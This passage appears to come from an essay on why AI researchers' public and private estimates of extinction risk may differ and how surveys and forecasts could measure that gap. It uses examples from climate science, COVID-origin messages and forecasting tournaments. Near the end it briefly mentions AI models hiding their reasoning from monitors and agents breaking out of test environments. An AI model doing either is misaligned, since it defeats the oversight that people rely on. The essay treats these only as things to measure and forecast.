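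No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied who would see AI researchers' answers. The closest ones varied what the researchers read instead. Field gave them different passages about risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that gave each of 525 AI researchers one of three versions of a story in which they work at a company and come to believe that its largest model has subjective experience. The versions differed in the safeguards. The experiment shows that surveyors can recruit several hundred AI researchers for a randomised study.

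### Following people from job to job

A study could also track researchers as they change employers. Every six months, it would ask several hundred researchers for a confidential risk estimate and measure the gap between that estimate and their public statements. When someone changed employers, the study would compare how much that person's gap changed with how much the gaps of colleagues who stayed changed over the same period.

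Suppose a researcher at a lab believes the risk is 10% but says 5%. A year later she has resigned, and she both believes and says 20%. Her public estimate has risen by 15 points, but her belief rose by 10, so at most 5 points come from the end of the pressure, though a newspaper might blame her old employer for all 15. If a colleague who stayed went from believing 10% and saying 5% to believing and saying 15%, the gap between what the colleague believes and says closed too, so resigning may have made no difference.

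Colleagues who stayed are especially important evidence in a case like Jacob Coxon's resignation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, which had not happened after earlier resignations. If people who keep their jobs become outspoken in the same week, events that week may explain his candor better than his resignation does.

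People often quit because they have changed their minds, so the most useful job changes to study are ones whose timing they didn't choose, such as layoffs. OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release former employees from their promise not to criticise it is also useful, because these people had already left and only the threat of being penalised for criticism changed. If the promise had been holding them back, they should have become more critical within weeks, compared with former DeepMind employees. But OpenAI was also getting unusually bad publicity that month, which gave everyone more reason to criticise it, and outsiders don't have a full list of who had signed.

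The new employer is also an audience. If a researcher moves from a lab to a safety nonprofit and her gap goes from −5 to +5, she may have escaped pressure to sound calm, come under pressure to sound alarmed, or both. Researchers who retire or leave for an ordinary software company are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google at 75 was therefore a cleaner test than most, but nobody seems to have recorded his confidential estimate beforehand.

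If researchers' negative gaps were just as large a year after they left the labs, when they had sold their shares and their contracts no longer restricted them, employers would be unlikely to be the cause of the caution. Positive gaps that lasted as long would be evidence against employers encouraging alarm. Pressure from mainstream machine learning would look less likely if people who moved from universities to labs didn't raise their public estimates relative to their confidential ones. If people who left the safety community's nonprofits and stopped applying for its grants overstated the risk as much as before, their old colleagues probably weren't the cause.

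Few people would supply this evidence. Bensinger's list of people working on long-term risks from AI had about 117 names in 2021. The field has grown since, but if a tenth of a group that size moved each year, about 12 people would move into, out of or between labs.

Small numbers also make people easy to identify. A record that reads "alignment researcher, left OpenAI in autumn 2026, believes 40%" could identify someone without a name. Clark and colleagues removed demographic details and written comments from the data they published, so other researchers can't fully check their results on age, gender and politics. An AI study couldn't publish its data with identifying details removed, because its analysis depends on each person's employer and leaving date. The surveyor could instead keep the records private, publish only averages for groups of ten or more, and let one outside team check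 the calculations. Participants would still have to trust the surveyor with a file that their employers might want to see.

Surveying lab employees is difficult with or without their lab's approval. After OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over contact with outsiders, an employee might sensibly ask permission before joining an outside study. If her lab approves, she may suspect that it will see her answers. A study that includes only labs that approve may also leave out the strictest ones. The surveyor could write to people privately and ask only for their opinions, not about unreleased models. The names under *Pacing the Frontier* would be a convenient mailing list of lab employees, but everyone on it has already been willing to speak publicly.

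### Comparing statements from the same month

Public statements can be compared without anyone's permission. The surveyor would choose a list of researchers before looking at what they had said, then gather every talk, interview, post and paper each of them produced in a single month. An assistant would remove anything that revealed the audience. Two other people would then record each probability and the outcome, date and conditions attached to it. Braghieri took a similar precaution with his students' written answers. Two readers classified them without knowing which students had expected their answers to be exposed, and agreed 86% of the time.

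Restricting the comparison to a month gives a researcher less time to change her mind, but she still might. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean estimate of the 89 people polled both before and after the Harvard event rose by about six points, to 56.9%. A safety workshop may persuade a researcher in the same way, so it would help to ask her a confidential question on the first morning and another on the last afternoon.

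Questions differ between venues, and conference organisers may have invited a researcher to talk about a technical method, so that risk never comes up. September 2026 would supply far more statements than most months, but people were changing their minds from day to day in response to the news, so a difference between two statements might not be due to the audience.

If researchers gave the same probabilities at machine-learning conferences as on podcasts, for the same outcome and date, that would count against pressure from mainstream machine learning. If they gave no higher figures at safety workshops than elsewhere, that would count against pressure from the safety community. However, someone who says 10% everywhere may have settled on a figure she can safely repeat to anyone, and a conference recording can reach all her audiences. The comparison would also be of little use for detecting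 pressure from employers, because they can hear all of these statements.

Very few researchers give a probability of extinction to two different audiences in the same month. Those who do are mostly famous, and have less to fear than a PhD student whose views on extinction come up only in casual conversation or at a job interview. Conference and workshop organisers could easily improve the evidence by agreeing on one written question and asking it of every speaker on every panel in a given month. Students and famous researchers would then answer the same question, and the organisers could record who declined.

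## Why a gap does not show which view is right

The experiment with named and unnamed answers could work perfectly and show that researchers who believe the risk is 11% tell reviewers 8%. We still wouldn't know whether the true risk is nearer 8% or 11%, because nobody in the experiment would have examined any AI.

Pressure explains why a person says something, but whether the statement is true depends on how AI systems will behave and what people will do about them, not on the audience.

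A researcher's private remarks are usually a better guide to what she believes than her public statements, but her belief may still be wrong. People who discover a gap between public and private statements tend to conclude that the private view is the correct one. If she privately puts the risk at 30%, she may have picked up that number from the friends she eats lunch with, or from a senior colleague whose judgement she trusts. She may also have made a mistake that nobody caught because she never published the argument.

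The public figure can even be the more accurate one. Geoffrey Hinton's usual 10–20% took other people's opinions into account, while his own higher estimate didn't. If those people had independent reasons for their opinions, listening to them probably improved his forecast, since an average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual ones. Anyone who prefers the higher figure because Hinton held it back is ignoring that information.

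### An example with numbers

In a simple model, the risk from AI is either high or low, and we think the two equally likely before hearing from anyone. Each researcher's private judgement is right 60% of the time. If all researchers speak freely, each is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to say "low" when the risk is low as when it is high. A researcher saying "high" is equally strong evidence that the risk is high.

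Now suppose pressure makes half the speakers say "low" whatever they think. The chance that a given speaker says "low" is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is high. Hearing "low" therefore favours low risk by a factor of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Only people who are free to speak say "high", so the chance that a given speaker says it is 0.3 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. Hearing "high" therefore still favours high risk by a factor of 1.5.

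A listener who allows for the pressure to say "low" needs about three "lows" to offset one "high". If seven out of ten researchers say "low", a listener who ignores the pressure will think low risk about five times as likely as high risk. One who allows for it will think high risk slightly more likely, by 1.3 to 1, because he expected at least seven "lows" whether the risk was high or low. With eight "lows", he would favor low risk, again by about 1.3 to 1.

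These conclusions all depend on the assumption that private judgements are right 60% of the time. If they were right only half the time, a speaker would be just as likely to say "low" whether the risk was low or high, and the same would be true of "high", so neither statement would be evidence about the risk. Many speakers would still be hiding what they think. A listener can use the gap to judge how far to discount public agreement, but needs other evidence to judge how accurate the private judgements are.

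A critic could object that discovering a gap should change our minds. Suppose a researcher has said publicly that the risk is low, and we then learn from her diary that she thinks it is high. The table gives the probability we should then assign to high risk if we started at 50%.

| Private judgements are right | After her public "low" | After reading the diary |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 47% | 60% |
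| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 53% | 40% |

The critic is right about the first row, where the diary changes our view a good deal. But it does so only because we assumed that she is right more often than chance. If people in her position are usually wrong, her secret fear should make us less worried.

The critic may answer that 60% is too low for people inside the labs, who have seen models that nobody else has. Their access is a good reason to listen to them and may be the best argument for taking private alarm seriously, but it would apply just as well if they had said "high" openly. Private opinions are also not exposed to the criticism that published ones attract, and colleagues influence each other. If ten of them privately think "high" and each worked it out alone, their opinions together favour high risk by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, but only by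 1.5 to 1 if nine of them took the opinion from the tenth.

### Morris and Loury

The economist Stephen Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studied a game with the same arithmetic. An adviser receives a signal that is right more than half the time, then reports to a decision maker. Good advisers share the decision maker's goals, while biased ones always push the same answer. Suppose half the advisers are biased toward "low risk", perhaps because they own shares in a lab, and the signal is right 60% of the time. If adviser and decision maker meet only once, good advisers report honestly, and a "low" report again multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.8/0.7. The listener therefore learns equally little whether half the speakers are frightened or half are biased.

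In Morris's model, the adviser and the decision maker then meet a second time. Biased advisers say "low" more often, so anyone who says it looks more likely to be biased, even if the risk later turns out to have been low. A good adviser who believes "low" but wants the decision maker to listen to her next year now has a reason to say "high". If she cares enough about next year, the decision maker learns nothing from what anyone says. She lies because she wants her honest advice to count later, not out of vanity or greed. If listeners suspect advisers of being alarmists rather than shareholders, the same reasoning pushes her toward "low".

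In Morris's game, advisers' concern for their reputations causes valuable information to be lost, but it also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners spot them. The lost information is valuable because Morris assumed that the adviser's signal is right more than half the time, so his proof can't show that the opinions people hide in real life are accurate.

Morris built on Glenn Loury's *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), which explains why listeners judge speakers in this way. The people most loyal to a community's values are usually those who most want to stay in good standing with it. Because the community shuns people who say offensive things, a person who says one anyway is less likely to be loyal, and listeners reason correctly when they infer this. They then consider what type of person would make the argument instead of whether it has merit.

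In Loury's account of the 1980s, some South Africans who had fought apartheid all their lives, such as Helen Suzman, opposed trade sanctions because they expected sanctions to do more harm than good. American activists didn't take them seriously. The racist government was the most visible proponent of the argument that sanctions would hurt black South Africans, so anyone who made that argument sounded as if they were taking the government's side. Judging the argument required finding out what sanctions would do to South Africa, because neither the government's support nor Suzman's record showed whether it was right.

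Someone who treats a private view as true because the speaker hid it makes the same mistake as the listeners, who also judge a claim by the circumstances in which the speaker makes it.

Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a lecture at Stanford, adds that most speakers now face several audiences at once and that the harshest one determines the risk of speaking. He says cautious, empirically minded people fall silent first, which leaves the extremes over-represented. This complicates the numerical example, in which pressure falls on people at random. If careful researchers yield to pressure first, those who still say "high" may be right less than 60% of the time, and their statements become weaker evidence too.

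Loury says he won't judge who is right on the subjects he discusses, but he also says that the debate about racial inequality gives too little weight to culture as a cause. His model supports the claim that people cite culture as a cause less often than they believe it is one. Research on inequality would have to show whether that belief is too strong or too weak.

### Climate scientists and "least drama"

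Researchers can sometimes check afterwards whether the cautious public view understated the risk. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", although sceptics accuse them of exaggerating to win attention and funding. They reviewed comparisons of actual outcomes with projections by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, and found more underestimates than overestimates. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006.

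Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in the IPCC's report. He put this down to fear of crying wolf, and there was a precedent. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, but the late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared. *The Washington Times* accused people at NASA of wanting to create panic, and a spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The science behind the warning was sound, and in 2011 the Arctic did get an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

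The underestimation need not come entirely from scientists stating milder views than they hold. Brysse and colleagues think the main cause may be scientists' own norms of restraint, which lead them to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. A scientist who does this may sincerely believe the milder estimate.

Later measurements have supported the gloomier guesses only in part. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* compares the rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years projected in the IPCC's 1996 report with the actual rise of 9 cm. The panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have slightly overestimated something else. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard rejects the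 idea that the field got climate change badly wrong, since scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. But the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers warn that ice-sheet models still miss some processes, and that governments may have to plan for a rise of at least a metre this century.

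Thirty years of satellite measurements tested the published numbers in a way no interview could have. Shanklin's remark gave people a reason to suspect that those numbers were too low, but nobody can check whether the private guesses would have been more accurate without figures for them.

### The virologists' messages

Some scientists' private estimates of the chance that COVID-19 came from a lab are now on record, but its origin is still unknown. In March 2020 *Nature Medicine* published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which called a laboratory origin implausible. Officials and journalists cited it widely. In July 2026 Senator Rand Paul released messages between four of its authors. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, Kristian Andersen put the chance of a lab origin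 at 30%, and Eddie Holmes put it at 20% and later at 10%. Fox News (2026) quotes Andersen writing in June 2020 that they had no "hard evidence one way or the other".

Paul told Fox News that the authors had lied. The messages do seem to show a gap, since few people would call something implausible if they gave it a 30% chance. But his committee contrasts the estimates with the paper's claim that nobody had manipulated the virus, which is a separate question because a lab worker can catch an unaltered virus. Its announcement also gives no dates for the estimates, and the authors may have changed their minds between the messages and the paper. They also hadn't hidden their first suspicion from Congress. Gounder (2026), in *Fact-check*, quotes written testimony in which Andersen called an engineered or lab-associated virus "our initial hypothesis".

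The messages give readers good reason to discount the paper's confidence, but they contain very little about where the virus came from. In a report released by the WHO (2025), a panel of 27 independent experts concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal origin. The WHO's head said that a lab leak must also remain under consideration, and China still hasn't shared early genetic sequences or details of safety conditions at laboratories in Wuhan. The panel found deliberate manipulation "largely unsupported", its chair said in Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*. *COVID's origins* (Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues, 2026), written by 23 of the panel's original members, again favoured an animal origin without claiming certainty.

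Some of the missing evidence may never be recovered. Gounder points out that the live mammals had left the Wuhan market before investigators began sampling, so nobody tested them. If researchers eventually prove an animal origin, the public description of a lab origin as "implausible" will have been closer to the truth than the private estimate of 30%.

Readers can also be too skeptical, for example by doubting the rest of virology because of overconfidence in one paper. In NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the virologist Felicia Goodrum worries that the continuing focus on the pandemic's origins may erode trust in research generally.

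### Forecasts that have come due

AI researchers can learn something about their own accuracy without waiting for a catastrophe. They can look for flaws in one another's arguments, as Alex Turner did with the counting argument for scheming. They can test whether a model hides its reasoning from its monitors, and the result won't depend on how frightened the tester is. They can also make forecasts with deadlines, which over time build a record of whose judgement has been good.

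In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, made forecasts about AI and other risks. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A common scoring method squares a forecast's distance from the outcome, so lower scores are better. The experts scored about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on several standard tests, and the superforecasters did so by more.

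People who expected fast progress did better on these questions, but not on every question. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it didn't.

Some forecasts are checked against what people later say rather than against events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that began in 2025, regularly collects forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In one of its first rounds, experts predicted on average that 23% of LEAP's own panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. An audience could therefore influence both the forecast and the outcome.

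LEAP's questions about harm are closer to the subject of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a round held in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031, so this forecast could start to be informative within five years.

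The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then AI can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work.

Even a clear question can resolve awkwardly. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because both models were already out, so a forecaster who had expected governments to step in that summer got no credit for being more or less right.

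### From progress to extinction

A good record of forecasting AI progress supports only part of a researcher's extinction estimate. Take two researchers who both put the risk at 10%. One thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI by some date, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. The other is sure that superhuman AI will arrive by then, and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. If it does arrive by that date, the first researcher should now put the risk at 50%, while the second should still put it at 10%. The second researcher forecast the arrival better, but that is no evidence about which of them is right about the danger.

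In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a median chance of about 0.4% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. When the organisers scored the questions that had come due by mid-2025, they found little sign that people who worried more about extinction had been either more or less accurate than others.

Still, a forecaster who thought a gold medal very unlikely because AI had never come close to one may be making the same mistake about loss of control, which has also never happened. The speed of progress also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on its panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one, and forecasters' records on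 mathematics competitions do little to settle that.

Waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct can't usefully settle the argument. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, and if none has happened by 2100, forecasts of 10% and 1% will both look reasonable.

Researchers can still forecast nearer events that bear on the danger, such as whether AI agents will break out of another test environment within a year, or whether outside evaluators will catch a new model hiding its reasoning. A researcher could answer such questions twice, once under her own name and once in confidence, and the surveyor could score both sets once the outcomes were known. If her confidential answers were more accurate on enough questions, we would have a reason to trust her private judgement on similar ones.
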